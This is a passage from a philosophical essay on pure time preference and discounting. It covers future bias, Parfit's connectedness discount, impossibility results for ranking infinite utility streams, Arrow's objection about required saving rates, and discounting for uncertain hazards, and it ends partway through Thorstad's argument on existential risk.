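Sullivan argues against future bias with an example in which someone can have 100 cookies now or 10 in an hour. Suppose this person gives no weight to past pleasures and isn't near-biased. She knows that once she has eaten the 100 cookies, they will mean nothing to her and she will wish she had 10 still to come. If she chooses the 10, she will never regret it. Sullivan holds that when you have all the relevant information, you may choose an option you know you will never regret over one you know you will. This principle permits her to choose the 10 cookies, which is absurd, so Sullivan rejects future bias.

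Timmerman would rather reject Sullivan's principle about regret. He compares an option that brings 11 units of good and a moment of pain that subtracts 1 unit with another that brings 5 units of good and no pain. An agent who chooses the first option will regret it only during the painful moment. It would be silly to give up half the net benefit to avoid this regret, but the principle seems to permit it. The counterexample is convincing because the choice is silly whatever we think about the past.

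Future bias also creates a problem for Sullivan's argument against near bias. The Success Principle is about how a life will go from now on, so by that principle the hospital patient should hope for ten hours of pain yesterday rather than one hour tomorrow. If the difference between past and future is arbitrary, the ban on arbitrary preferences implies that she should hope for the one hour tomorrow. Campbell (2019), in a review of *Time Biases*, suggests applying the Success Principle to a life as a whole. That removes the conflict, but a future-biased person has no reason to accept the new principle, since it already assumes that past pains count.

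Future bias is less worrying in practice than near bias. A preference about the past rarely does us harm, while near bias regularly leaves people with toothache and too little money in old age. Sullivan thinks both biases evolved because our ancestors did better when they had stronger feelings about what they could control. This would help explain why people tend to be future-biased about their own pains but not about other people's. But explaining why we have these feelings doesn't settle whether we should follow them.

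### Ties to a later self

Parfit's best-known defence of near bias relies on psychological connections, not dates. A person is connected to herself at another time by particular links, such as remembering something she saw, carrying out an intention, or keeping a belief or a character trait. Fewer of these links usually hold over longer periods. Parfit argued that if they are part of what gives her a reason to care about her future, she can rationally care less when fewer of them remain.

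Parfit distinguished connectedness, which consists of direct psychological links, from continuity, which is an overlapping chain of strong connections. He suggested counting a connection as strong if it includes at least half as many direct links as hold over an ordinary day in most people's lives. A woman of 70 may have few direct links to herself at 20, but each day of her life was strongly connected to the next, so she is continuous with her younger self, and this continuity doesn't fade over her lifetime as connectedness does.

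Suppose two people weight their later welfare by the share of their present links that will survive. A village doctor is 30, and at 60 he will still have 97% of his present links, weighted by importance. His pains thirty years from now count 97% as much as his pains today, a discount of only 0.1% a year. His sister is about to join a religious order and will have kept only 40% of her links after three years, so her pains then count 40% as much as her pains today, a discount of 26% a year. If the doctor didn't change at all, he would have no discount, however long he lived.

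A discount for weakened connections can give a later date more weight than an earlier one. Podgorski imagines a student who will soon go through a phase of extreme socialism and then return to her earlier views. She may be more closely connected to herself in ten years than in two, so she should care more about the later date. Parfit accepted that he was defending a discount for weakened connections and not for time itself. His argument therefore does not support a positive δ, even for someone whose connections happen to fade steadily.

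Research cited by Podgorski, including a 2017 paper by Urminsky, suggests that people discount partly because they feel less connected to their future selves. If so, Parfit may have correctly described one cause of impatience. But people can be wrong about how much they will change, and the fact that they discount for this reason doesn't make it a good one.

Brink rejects the view that we have less reason to care about a future self who has changed. It would imply, he argues, that an addict has less reason to recover and a neo-Nazi has less reason to become tolerant, although prudence recommends such self-improvement. But Brink also says that changes we bring about ourselves preserve connectedness, which weakens his objection. An addict who plans his own recovery is carrying out an intention, so on Brink's account he may remain closely connected to the person who recovers.

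Brink's objection about parts and wholes is harder to answer. The woman's life at 70 is just as much a part of her life as today is, even if today has more links to tomorrow. Parfit had replied by comparing a life to a family. Cousins and children are equally relatives, but my cousin doesn't have as strong a claim to my estate as my children have. Brink answers that the estate in this example belongs to one member of the family, and that equal shares would seem right if it belonged to the whole family. So the disagreement is about whether the one choosing is the whole person, who has no obvious reason to favour the stages closest to today, or the present self, who might.

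Sullivan denies that identity comes in degrees. In her book, a stressed, outgoing lawyer will become quiet and peaceful on a meditation retreat, and she thinks he has as much reason as ever to care about what happens to him there. Campbell replies that the lawyer may have had a quiet side all along, in which case his connectedness hasn't fallen. But if the retreat rewired him and removed all his current goals, caring less about the result might not be so irrational.

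The philosopher Jeff McMahan describes a more drastic change. You are 20 and have a disease that will kill you within five years. A treatment would give you about sixty more years, and a better life than you would otherwise have, but it would destroy all your memories and radically change your character. McMahan expects most people to doubt that accepting it would be rational, and he thinks this is because you are only weakly connected to the person who would enjoy those years.

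Podgorski answers with a case about pain. Jekyll needs a painful operation and must take a pill that will remove his memories and change his personality for a day. The operation will last one hour if he has it before taking the pill, and two hours if he has it while the pill is working. It seems clear that he should choose one hour. But if weak connections to a later self could justify giving up decades of good life, they should also justify choosing the two-hour operation, since Jekyll will be barely connected to his present self while the pill is working.

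Podgorski suggests that people who refuse McMahan's treatment are protecting their present projects and relationships, which the treatment would end. That explains why they don't treat Jekyll's pain the same way, since he will still want to avoid pain whatever else changes. A woman may therefore have good reason to care less about hobbies she will take up at 70 and now finds pointless, but this gives her no reason to care less about how much her teeth will hurt then.

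### Ahmed's case against the connectedness discount

Ahmed (2018), in *Rationality and Future Discounting*, considers Parfit's argument about the best justification of near bias but argues that it fails. He objects that people's links to their present selves fade at different speeds, with everyday memories usually disappearing sooner than character traits, so connectedness falls steeply at first and more slowly later.

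In Ahmed's deliberately exaggerated example, Alice loses half her memories and a fifth of her character traits each day. She counts both as links to her later self, gives them equal weight, and values her later welfare in proportion to the links that remain. She keeps 65% of her links after one day, 44.5% after two and about 32% after three. A unit of welfare in two days is therefore worth 0.68 units tomorrow, but a unit in three days is worth 0.72 units in two days. She is more patient about the later delay, so if she discounts in the same way every day, she will sometimes reverse her preferences.

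Ahmed uses even steeper discounting to show how this can leave her worse off. She expects 60 units of welfare on Wednesday and 60 on Thursday. On Monday, she counts a Thursday unit as 0.8 of a Wednesday unit, but on Tuesday she will count it as only 0.2.

| | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 60 |
| After Monday's trade (gives up 20 on Wednesday for 30 on Thursday) | 40 | 90 |
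| After Tuesday's trade (gives up 40 on Thursday for 10 on Wednesday) | 50 | 50 |

She accepts both trades and ends up worse off on both days. Ahmed notes that foresight doesn't prevent this. If she knows that she will accept Tuesday's trade whatever happens, refusing Monday's would leave her with 70 and 20, which she values at 86 on Monday. Accepting both would leave her with 50 and 50, which she values at 90, so she still accepts Monday's trade.

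Parfit also thought continuity mattered, but adding it doesn't solve the problem. Continuity acts like a link that never breaks, so it makes Alice's discount level off even more. She could instead weight her future welfare by her confidence that continuity will last. Ahmed shows that this discount can be consistent, but it depends on the risk that she won't survive and would disappear if she were certain to survive. It therefore isn't the near bias she wanted to justify.

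Alice would avoid the loss if she grew more patient over time in exactly the way that kept her valuations of Wednesday and Thursday consistent. Ahmed asks why how long she has already lived should affect how much she cares about next week. Podgorski, following the philosopher Richard Pettigrew, replies that it needn't. She has a reason to discount a delay less if she knows she will change less during it. That is true, but her character would change at exactly the rate needed to prevent every reversal only by a remarkable coincidence.

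A better reply is that this kind of loss doesn't prove that Alice's preferences are irrational. Pettigrew argues that, by her present standards, no other preferences would serve her better in every situation. With neutral preferences she would turn down Tuesday's trade, but she would also turn down small early benefits that she now wants more than large late ones. Others argue that she never controls both choices at once. On Monday she would gladly make the first trade and forbid the second, and only her inability to bind herself until Wednesday stops her. *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting* (Callender 2018) goes further and holds that non-exponential discounting is often perfectly rational.

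Ahmed says only that such preferences are plausibly irrational, which seems about right. His example is a serious problem for anyone who believes that a rational person must stay consistent over time. For someone who doesn't believe this, Jekyll's operation is a more serious problem than Ahmed's example, since it involves a single decision and no trades.

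## Endless futures and the demand to save everything

Defenders of a positive δ also make a more formal argument, that an agent who counts all dates equally may be unable to compare futures that never end. One unit of utility a year for ever and two units a year for ever both add up to infinity, so the totals don't show that the second future is better. At a discount rate of 5% a year, the first is worth 20 units and the second 40.

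### The go player and the store of grain

One participant in an online discussion of discounting imagined a man who will play the board game Go forever. He gains a unit of utility for each win and loses one for each defeat. If he plays slowly, a game takes an hour and he wins 70% of the time, and if he plays quickly, it takes twenty minutes and he wins 60%. His expected total is infinite either way, but he can still compare expected utility per hour. Slow play brings 0.4 units an hour and quick play 0.6, so he should play quickly.

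Then a professional offers him lessons. Each week of lessons costs 50 units, keeps him away from the coffee shop, and turns 1% of his losses into wins. Suppose he plays 150 quick games a week, which earn him 30 units. The first week of lessons costs him 80 units, including the winnings he misses, and then brings in an extra 1.2 units a week for ever, so it pays for itself in about 67 weeks. The second week costs slightly more and brings in slightly less, but its benefit also lasts for ever, so he should buy that too. The same is true of every later week. If he buys every week of lessons that is worth buying, he will never play again, and he will lose 50 units a week for ever.

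If the player discounts the future at 5% a year, his best plan is to take lessons for 189 weeks, a little over three and a half years, and then stop. At 1%, it is to stop after 344 weeks. The participant regarded discounting as the standard way to avoid such puzzles, but the player has no reason within the puzzle to choose one rate over the other.

An endless future can cause trouble even when every total is finite. Suppose a woman has 100 sacks of grain, and the store grows by 5% for each year she leaves it alone. She has to eat it all in one year, and each sack is worth one unit of utility whenever she eats it. After ten years she would have 163 sacks, and after a century about 13,150. She can easily compare these totals, but whichever year she chooses, the next would be better, so she never eats anything. The economist Tjalling Koopmans describes a similar case in his contribution to *Study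 week on the econometric approach to development planning*, a volume from the Pontifical Academy of Sciences. He found that, under some assumptions about a growing economy, it will "always increase utility to delay still further" the reward for an initial sacrifice.

A discount helps the woman only if it is steep enough. At 5% a year, each year's delay multiplies the value of the grain by 0.95 × 1.05, or 0.9975, so she eats it at once. At 3%, each year's delay multiplies the value by about 1.02, so she waits forever. A limit on her appetite would help her even without a discount, because if she has no use for more than 1,000 sacks, she can eat in year 48 and lose nothing.

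### What Koopmans proved

Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, gave the case for discounting a general form. He looked for a utility function that gives a number to every endless programme of consumption, with higher numbers for better programmes. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists his five postulates, none of which mentions impatience:

1. Continuity: programmes that differ only slightly get numbers that differ only slightly.
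2. Sensitivity: changing the first period alone can change the number.
3. Non-complementarity: the ranking of options for the first period doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows doesn't depend on the first period.
4. Stationarity: if two programmes begin with the same first period, removing it and moving everything else forward doesn't change their ranking.
5. Boundedness: some programme is at least as good as all the others, and some programme is at least as bad.

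Koopmans proved that these postulates imply impatience, at least for broad classes of programmes. An impatient agent wants the better of two consecutive periods to come first if the same future follows either way.

To see why, suppose the utility function is a weighted sum. Stationarity then makes each period's weight the same multiple, k, of the weight before it. If k were 1 and a good period were worth one unit more than a bad one, a programme with N good periods would be worth N units more than a programme with none. N can be as large as we like, so no finite utility would be high enough for the programme in which every period is good. So k must be less than 1, which means the agent discounts.

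The proof is valid, but someone who favours neutrality can reject Koopmans's premises. He requires a single number for every possible future and a highest number among them, which already rules out adding up equal benefits without end. Koopmans doesn't seem to have thought the result showed whose welfare matters. In the *Study week* volume, he considers valuing an extra unit of consumption per worker equally in every future decade. He calls the lack of a suitable utility function a technical difficulty and looks for a way around it.

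### Equal treatment without a utility function

Later economists required less than Koopmans did, but they usually kept two principles. Finite anonymity holds that swapping the utilities of finitely many generations makes an outcome neither better nor worse. The strong Pareto principle holds that an outcome is better if it is better for at least one generation and worse for none.

Diamond (1965), in *The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams*, examined which assumptions about an infinite future lead to impatience. According to Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, Diamond's main result is that no complete, transitive and continuous ranking can satisfy both finite anonymity and the Pareto principle. A complete ranking compares every pair of streams. For continuity, Diamond measures the distance between two streams by the largest gap between them in any one period.

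Continuity is a demanding condition when time never ends. Suppose every generation will have 10 units of utility. Giving the first generation 100 more is clearly an improvement. But suppose the gift takes a millionth of a unit from every later generation. An agent who adds up gains and losses will reject it, because the losses pass 100 units after a hundred million generations and keep growing. She would also reject it if each generation lost only a billionth of a unit, but not if they lost nothing. Her preference therefore jumps at zero, which violates continuity. (She relies on totals, which isn't necessary for Diamond's proof.) The jump seems reasonable, because a tiny loss to each of endlessly many people isn't a small loss overall. Anyone who agrees can keep neutrality and give up continuity.

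Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) dropped the continuity requirement. They proved that no function can assign a real number to every endless stream while satisfying finite anonymity and strong Pareto, even if each generation's utility can only be 0 or 1.

The short proof begins with a list of all the fractions between 0 and 1, in some order. Each number p between 0 and 1 defines a stream in which generation n has utility 1 if the nth fraction is below p, and 0 otherwise. Raising one generation from 0 to 1 improves the stream, so the improved stream must be assigned a higher number than the original, which leaves a gap between the numbers assigned to the two streams.

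The same construction gives a gap for any larger number q. Infinitely many fractions lie between p and q, so infinitely many generations have 1 in q's stream and 0 in p's. With two generations swapped if necessary, q's stream is better than even the improved stream for p, so q's gap lies entirely above p's. Every number between 0 and 1 therefore has a separate gap. Each gap contains a fraction, and separate gaps contain different fractions. But there are more numbers between 0 and 1 than there are fractions, so these gaps can't all exist.

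### Rankings that nobody can write down

An agent can rank outcomes without giving them numbers, and the economist Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that complete, neutral rankings of endless streams exist. He began with the comparisons that follow from the two principles alone. One stream is better than another if, after we swap finitely many of its generations, it is better for someone and worse for nobody. This leaves many pairs unranked, so Svensson used a theorem that any such partial ranking can be extended to a complete one. The theorem relies on the axiom of choice, which lets mathematicians assume infinitely many selections without giving a rule for making them, so his proof doesn't show what the complete ranking is.

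Zame proved that nobody can do much better. He considered complete and transitive rankings that satisfy finite anonymity and prefer any stream that is better for every generation. (When each generation's utility can only be 0 or 1, he requires strong Pareto instead.) The axioms behind almost all of formal economics and classical analysis, which include only a weak form of the axiom of choice, are not enough to prove or disprove that such a ranking exists. Even with the full axiom, nobody can prove that any explicitly defined ranking has all these properties. Luc Lauwers (2010) reached a similar conclusion by showing that such a ranking would yield a "non-Ramsey set", an object from a branch of mathematics that grew out of Frank Ramsey's work.

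Zame also claimed, mistakenly, that a neutral ranking must leave almost all pairs of streams without a strict preference. In a 2025 correction with the same title as his paper, Greinecker and Nielsen slightly modify Svensson's method to get a neutral ranking with a strict preference between almost all pairs. They confirm that Zame's other results still hold, so nobody can state the rule such a ranking follows.

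If there is a limit on how good or bad any one year can be, a discounter can compare every pair of endless futures by their discounted sums. This is an advantage for someone who has to make decisions, but it is a strange reason to think that a person born later matters less.

### Swapping infinitely many generations

Finite anonymity may look like too weak a form of neutrality. If dates don't matter, it seems that any rearrangement should be allowed, including one that moves every generation.

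Suppose utility alternates for ever between 0 and 1, starting with 0. We then raise the first generation from 0 to 1:

Before: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

After: 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, …

The first generation is better off and nobody is worse off, so the second stream is better. But both streams contain infinitely many 1s and infinitely many 0s, so we can match the 1s in one stream with the 1s in the other, in order, and do the same with the 0s. The second stream is therefore a rearrangement of the first, and unrestricted anonymity implies that they are equally good. We have to give up either unrestricted anonymity or the Pareto principle, and few people would give up Pareto.

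Unrestricted anonymity also has the odd result that we can't rank a future with 999 good years in every thousand above a future with one, because each contains infinitely many good and bad years. A participant in another online discussion, using a similar pair of repeating futures, argued that any utilitarian should be able to prefer the better one without being accused of caring about dates. He thought unrestricted rearrangement more suitable for people standing in an endless line at a single moment. That contrast is hard to defend, since an endless line with 999 happy people in every thousand also seems better than a line with one. In both cases we use the order to judge how common happiness is, which doesn't favour anyone for being early.

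### Neutral rules and what they leave out

Several rules keep finite anonymity and can be written down, but they leave some pairs of futures unranked or treat too many as equal. *Intergenerational equity and infinite-population ethics*, a survey by Pivato and Fleurbaey (2024), describes core rankings, which every ranking with certain desirable properties must agree with. An agent can accept a core ranking and leave the remaining pairs open.

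Overtaking settles more of them. Under the definition in *Problems and Solutions in Infinite Ethics*, future X is better than future Y if, after some date, X's running total stays ahead of Y's. This rule also implies that the go player should play quickly and that each extra week of lessons is better than stopping, so it doesn't give him a best number of weeks. It can't rank two futures whose running totals keep drawing level or changing places. *On the Impossibility of Representing Infinite Utility Streams* (Crespo, Núñez and Rincón-Zapatero, 2007) proved that no function can assign numbers to futures so that the better future under this rule always gets the higher number.

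Overtaking also depends on the order of events. A future that endlessly repeats two units of happiness followed by one of misery overtakes a future with neither, while one that endlessly repeats two units of misery followed by one of happiness falls behind it. Yet both repeating futures contain infinitely many units of happiness and infinitely many of misery.

Futures can also be compared by their long-run average utility per year instead of by running totals. This ranks more pairs in some cases, but nothing that happens in a finite period affects the average. A million years of famine would make no difference if the future after it were the same. Nor would the utility the go player gives up for any finite number of lessons.

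Zame defines another rule, the "patient limit", on which X is better than Y if its discounted total is higher at every positive discount rate below some level. Under this definition, one unit this year beats one unit next year, because its discounted total is higher at every positive rate. So the rule isn't neutral, although Zame presents it as an example of equal treatment. We can repair it by requiring that X's lead doesn't shrink to zero as the rate approaches zero.

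Bounded utility can mean a ceiling on the utility of each year or of the whole future. Ramsey used a ceiling on each year, which he called Bliss, and added up how far each year fell short of it. If the shortfalls start at 8 units and halve every year, they add up to 16, a finite total that can be compared with others. The method fails for futures that never approach Bliss. A future that is always one unit short and one that is always two units short both have an infinite total shortfall, so their totals can't rank them.

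Capping the value of the whole future gives every plan a finite value. But if that value depends only on the undiscounted total, all endless good futures are valued equally, at the cap, and the agent has no reason to prefer two units of utility a year to one. Basu and Mitra's theorem also applies to bounded functions, so no choice of cap will satisfy both principles.

The table shows how these rules compare three pairs of futures.

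| Rule | 2, then 1 for ever, or 1 for ever? | 1, 0, 1, 0, … or 0, 1, 0, 1, …? | 100, then 0.99 for ever, or 1 for ever? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pareto and finite swaps only | First | Unranked | Unranked |
| Overtaking | First | Unranked | Second |
| Long-run average | Equal | Equal | Second |
| Patient limit, repaired | First | First | Second |
| Ceiling on the whole future | Equal | Equal | Equal |
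| 5% annual discount | First | First | First |

### Changing the values or improving the mathematics

Yudkowsky told people who adjusted an AI's values to avoid infinite sums that they should work out how to deal with the infinities instead. He is right that the convenience of a finite sum is poor evidence about what matters. If each year's utility stays within fixed limits, a discount rate of 0.0001% a year makes the total finite just as 5% does, and it leaves a benefit a century away with 99.99% of its weight. So the need for finite totals can't justify the rates that people argue about.

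This argument doesn't support every kind of discount either. Under the hyperbolic function D(t) = 1/(1 + 0.05t), one unit of utility a year for ever adds up to infinity, because the weights shrink too slowly. The same is true of Lloyd's curve, which levels off above zero. Even an exponential discount gives an infinite total if utility grows faster than the weights fall. A discussant of Koopmans's paper in the *Study week* volume suggested imagining that people had been optimising "since the beginning of time". If time has no beginning, an exponential curve extended backwards gives the past an infinite total weight.

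But Yudkowsky's answer is too optimistic if it means that better mathematics could give a neutral agent everything she wants. The theorems show that if she keeps finite anonymity and strong Pareto, she has to leave some pairs unranked or rely on a ranking that nobody can specify. And even with a complete ranking, the go player has no best number of lessons. He should choose a large number and then go back to playing. That isn't irrational, since any other finite choice would have the same defect, and never playing is far worse.

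Leaving some pairs of endless futures unranked seems less bad than adopting a 5% discount. The pairs that overtaking fails to rank mostly involve strange patterns that never settle down, while a 5% discount changes how we compare a death today with a death in a century. A discounter can make this change almost negligible by choosing a tiny rate, but then she has to say that later people matter very slightly less, and her only reason is that the sums work out better. A small yearly chance of extinction could also make the sums finite, without any claim about whose welfare matters.

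### Arrow's objection

Stern and the economist Peter Hammond (2018) report that Kenneth Arrow accepted Koopmans's argument, "perhaps rather reluctantly". Arrow's 1999 essay *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* is also known for his objection that neutrality would demand far too much of people alive now. This objection doesn't depend on ranking every conceivable future.

Suppose people alive now can give up any amount of their income once, and each unit they give up provides a small benefit to every later generation, forever. If all generations count equally, they should give up all of it, because each unit, including the last, is a limited loss to them and an unlimited total benefit to later generations.

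A more ordinary case gives less extreme results. Suppose all income comes from wealth, which earns a constant return r, and people save a share s of that income. Wealth and consumption then grow at a rate of sr. By the Ramsey formula, the best growth rate is (r − δ)/η, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. Setting the two rates equal gives the best saving rate:

s = (r − δ)/(ηr)

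When δ is 0, r cancels out and s = 1/η. If η is 2, a neutral society should save half its income, whether its investments earn 1% a year or 10%. As η falls towards 1, the best saving rate rises towards 100%. When η is 1, there is no best plan, because saving everything would mean never consuming anything, as in the grain example. The table shows the best saving rates when r is 5%.

| η | δ = 0 | δ = 1% | δ = 4% |
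|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 80% | 20% |
| 1.5 | 67% | 53% | 13% |
| 2 | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| 4 | 25% | 20% | 5% |

Ramsey noticed in 1928 that his rule required much more saving than anyone would normally suggest, but he still kept δ at zero in his main argument.

When η is above 1, utility has a ceiling, so we can avoid infinite totals for these plans by adding up shortfalls from that ceiling, as Ramsey did. With η at 2 and a 5% return, consumption grows by 2.5% a year, and the shortfalls add up to about 41 times the first year's. The neutral agent can therefore rank these plans. Arrow's objection is that she may not like the result.

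A modest discount still leaves the required saving rate high. With η at 1 and δ at 1%, it is 80% of income. Anyone who uses pure time preference to bring the rate down to 20% needs a δ of 4%, and so has to accept giving the welfare of someone a century from now less than 2% of its full weight.

The high figures also depend on the assumption that wealth produces all income and that extra wealth always earns the same return. In the standard growth model, machines need workers, and each extra machine adds less than the one before. Suppose a third of income goes to the owners of capital, capital wears out by 5% a year, and better technology raises incomes by 2% a year. With δ at 0, the best long-run saving rate, including the cost of replacing worn-out machines, is then about 26% if η is 2 and about 33% if η is 1. That is high for many countries but far below 100%.

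Someone who still finds the demand excessive could choose a higher η, perhaps because she objects to making people poorer now to benefit richer people later. With η at 4, the simple formula gives a saving rate of only 25%. But a high η can also require drastic redistribution today, as Stern and Taylor pointed out to Nordhaus, so it is a mistake to choose η just to get a comfortable saving rate.

A direct limit on how much each generation must give up avoids that problem. Mogensen lists Arrow among the economists who have suggested that partiality towards nearer generations could justify a positive δ, but such partiality doesn't make a later person's pain less bad.

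Yudkowsky also argued from an unwelcome conclusion when he objected to trading 168 later torture victims for one today, so neutralists can't dismiss Arrow's objection just because it takes this form. But the trade Yudkowsky rejected depends on very little besides the discount, while the demand to save half our income depends on neutrality together with a constant return, a particular value of η, and a duty to produce the greatest total utility however much we must sacrifice. The duty is the most doubtful of these. It would already require well-off people to give most of their money to poor strangers alive today, and discounting the future wouldn't remove that demand.

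## Discounting for the chance that the future never comes

An agent who counts every date equally may still give later benefits less weight, because they may never arrive. Suppose a stream of benefits has the same chance, h, of ending for good each year. A benefit due in t years arrives only if the stream survives t years in a row, and the chance of that is (1 − h)^t. If the agent gets nothing once the stream has ended, her expected utility is

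Σ (1 − h)^t u(t)

This is a discounted sum with D(t) = (1 − h)^t. When h, the hazard rate, is 5%, the weights are the same as in Yudkowsky's examples, although the agent's δ is zero. In the previous section, one unit of utility a year for ever was worth 20 units to someone who discounts at 5%. It is also worth 20 to a neutral agent facing a 5% hazard, because she can expect to receive 20 units before the stream ends.

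*Uncertain Lifetime, Life Insurance, and the Theory of the Consumer* (Yaari 1965) brought this reasoning into the theory of saving. Economists have understood since then that the risk of death and pure time preference enter an agent's calculations in the same way, as *Diminishing Impatience* (Halevy 2005) explains. The agent multiplies the utility of each date by her chance of living to see it and by any pure discount factor she has. *On Uncertain Lifetimes* presents a model in which survival probabilities are the only source of discounting, and traces the model to one of Yaari's cases.

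An observer can't easily separate the two weights because they multiply. An agent with a 2% annual hazard and a pure time preference of 3% a year multiplies 0.98 by 0.97, so later utility loses about 4.9% of its weight each year, just as it would with a 4.9% hazard and no time preference.

### When the hazard is unknown

The agent may not know how large the hazard is. Suppose an animal has hidden food in 1,000 places, 500 exposed and 500 sheltered, and can't tell which are which. Each month, rivals find half of the remaining exposed stores but only 5% of the sheltered ones. The animal loses 275 stores in the first month, or 27.5%. After a year, about 270 sheltered stores remain and probably none of the exposed ones, so from then on it loses only about 5% a month. The loss rate falls because the exposed stores are gone, even though no single place has become safer.

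Sozou (1998), in *On hyperbolic discounting and uncertain hazard rates*, showed that uncertainty of this kind can produce a hyperbolic curve. Let the stream end at any moment, with a constant but unknown hazard λ (lambda), so that the chance of surviving t years is e^(−λt). Suppose the agent's beliefs about λ follow an exponential distribution with mean k, which makes small hazards more likely than large ones. Her overall chance of survival is the average of e^(−λt) over all possible hazards:

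∫ e^(−λt) × (1/k)e^(−λ/k) dλ = (1/k) / (t + 1/k) = 1/(1 + kt)

With k at 5% a year, an agent who is uncertain about the hazard would put the chance of surviving a century at about 17%. If the agent were certain that the hazard was 5% a year, that chance would be only about 0.7%.

She should also expect a lower hazard the longer she survives. *Hyperbolic discounting*, a blog post about Sozou's result, gives the example of a deal that is still in force after 80 months. Its hazard is probably low, so it will probably still be in force after 100 months. Under the formula above, an agent who has survived s years should expect a hazard of k/(1 + ks). If she began by expecting 5%, she should expect 2.5% after twenty years and about 0.8% after a hundred.

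This is why her hyperbolic curve doesn't have to make her inconsistent. In an earlier section, an agent with the curve 1/(1 + t) planned to take 15 units in eleven years over 10 units in ten, but changed her mind when the time came. An agent who has no time preference but doesn't know the hazard has the same curve when k = 1, and she makes the same plan. But if both benefits are still available after ten years, she has learned that the hazard is probably low. Her chance of surviving one more year is 11/12, which makes the later benefit worth 13.75 units to her, so she waits as planned.

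Halevy proves that this holds for any pattern of hazards. When an agent reaches year s, she divides her original chance of surviving to each later date by her original chance of reaching year s. Every remaining weight rises in the same proportion, which is the condition Lattimore and Hutter found, so her ranking of plans stays the same. Consistency therefore doesn't restrict the hazard, but by Strotz's theorem, any pure time preference she has must still be exponential.

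This holds only if she faces the same risk throughout. If a stranger offers her a similar deal in ten years, she will have learned nothing about whether he will keep his word, so she may reasonably take the 10 units at once.

### Whether hazards explain people's impatience

Takahashi, Ikeda and Hasegawa (2007), in *A hyperbolic decay of subjective probability of obtaining delayed rewards*, tested Sozou's account on 31 students in Tokyo. The students chose between imaginary sums of money now and 1,000 yen after delays of a week to 25 years. They then estimated the chance that they would receive the delayed money.

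Their estimates fell along a hyperbola, as the account requires, and students whose estimates fell faster discounted more. But students who discounted more steeply did not reliably react more strongly to a falling chance of payment. Takahashi and colleagues conclude that caution about risk doesn't account for the discounting. The lack of a correlation in such a small group is weak evidence, but the study gives no reason to think that a hazard explains all of people's impatience.

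The risk of death fits the account less well than the risk of broken promises does. It rises with age from the early teens, so on its own it would make people discount distant years more steeply than near ones. Halevy answers that people don't know how frail they are, and each year they survive suggests that they are less frail than they feared. In a simple version of his model, this outweighs ageing only if the yearly risk of death a person initially expects is higher than the rate at which ageing increases it. If ageing raised the risk by 9% a year, she would have to start out expecting a yearly risk above 9%, which is far too high for a healthy young adult. Halevy could lower this figure by assuming that people differ enormously in frailty, but the explanation works more naturally for promises.

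### Averaging over discount rates

The economist Martin Weitzman found a similar pattern in interest rates. He noticed that hardly anyone thinks a catastrophe four centuries away is much less important than one three centuries away, though a constant rate of 3% would make it about a twentieth as important. In *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (1998), he treats the rate itself as uncertain, because nobody knows how productive investments will be in the distant future. He argues that we should average the weights that the possible rates produce rather than the rates themselves.

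Suppose rates of 1% and 5%, compounded continuously, are equally likely.

| Years ahead | Weight at 1% | Weight at 5% | Average weight | Constant rate giving that average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.905 | 0.607 | 0.756 | 2.80% |
| 50 | 0.607 | 0.082 | 0.344 | 2.13% |
| 100 | 0.368 | 0.007 | 0.187 | 1.67% |
| 500 | 0.007 | almost 0 | 0.003 | 1.14% |

The average of the two rates is 3%, but after a century the average weight is almost four times what a constant 3% would give. After 500 years it is about 11,000 times as large. By then the 5% scenario contributes almost nothing to the average, so the weight is about half what it would be if the rate were certain to be 1%. Weitzman proves that the effective rate always falls towards the lowest possible rate. In Sozou's example the possible hazards go all the way down to zero, so the effective rate falls towards zero.

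Averaging the weights needs more defence for interest rates than for hazards. The economist Christian Gollier pointed out in 2004 that an investor who averages future values gets the opposite result. A dollar invested for a century grows to about $2.72 at 1% and $148 at 5%. The average is about $76, equivalent to a constant rate of 4.3%. A project that costs $1 now and pays $20 in a century passes Weitzman's test, because $20 × 0.187 is about $3.75, but it fails Gollier's, because $20 is less than $76. Most economists in the debate think something like Weitzman's conclusion is right, though they disagree about why. Hazards don't raise this puzzle, because the weights are probabilities of survival, and an agent has to average them to calculate expected utility.

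Halevy adds, following the economist Omar Azfar, that Weitzman's approach leads to inconsistent choices when it averages over a discount rate that is constant but unknown. That seems right if the possible rates are different opinions about how much later welfare matters. We learn something about a hazard by surviving another year, but we don't learn which of those opinions is correct, so someone who takes a new average each year will reverse some of her decisions, like the planner who kept averaging her citizens' time preferences.

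### Humanity's chance of survival

Stern's 0.1% a year represents the annual risk of human extinction. At that rate, humanity has about a 90% chance of surviving the next century, so welfare a century from now keeps about 90% of its weight. This discount is too small to help with Arrow's objection, since in the simple saving model, with η at 2 and a 5% return, it lowers the best saving rate only from 50% of income to 49%.

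The same rate implies a 99.3% chance of extinction within 5,000 years and less than one chance in 22,000 of surviving for 10,000, according to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a post on a discussion forum. People have already been farming for about 10,000 years. The author finds the figure for the next century plausible but the two longer-term figures much too pessimistic, and blames the assumption that the risk of extinction is known and never changes.

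The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high. If we find annual hazards of 0.1% and 0.01% equally believable, we should average the chances of survival, as in Weitzman's table. The chance of surviving 10,000 years is then about 18%, nearly all of it from the lower hazard. If we averaged the two hazards first, we would get only 0.4%.

### Thorstad's argument from high risk

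Longtermists hold that the best things we can do today are usually those that most benefit the far future. Many of them also think humanity is in great danger. Toby Ord, for example, puts the chance of an existential catastrophe (extinction, or the permanent loss of humanity's potential) by 2100 at one in six. David Thorstad argues in *High risk, low reward* that the second view weakens the case for the first, because a risk that stays high lowers the expected value of the far future.

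In his simplest model, every century that people survive has the same value, v, and every century carries the same risk of extinction, r. Surviving this century then secures an expected value of v/r, counting this century and everything after it. Suppose we can reduce this century's risk by a fraction f. Our chance of surviving it rises by f × r, so the benefit is

f × r × v/r = fv

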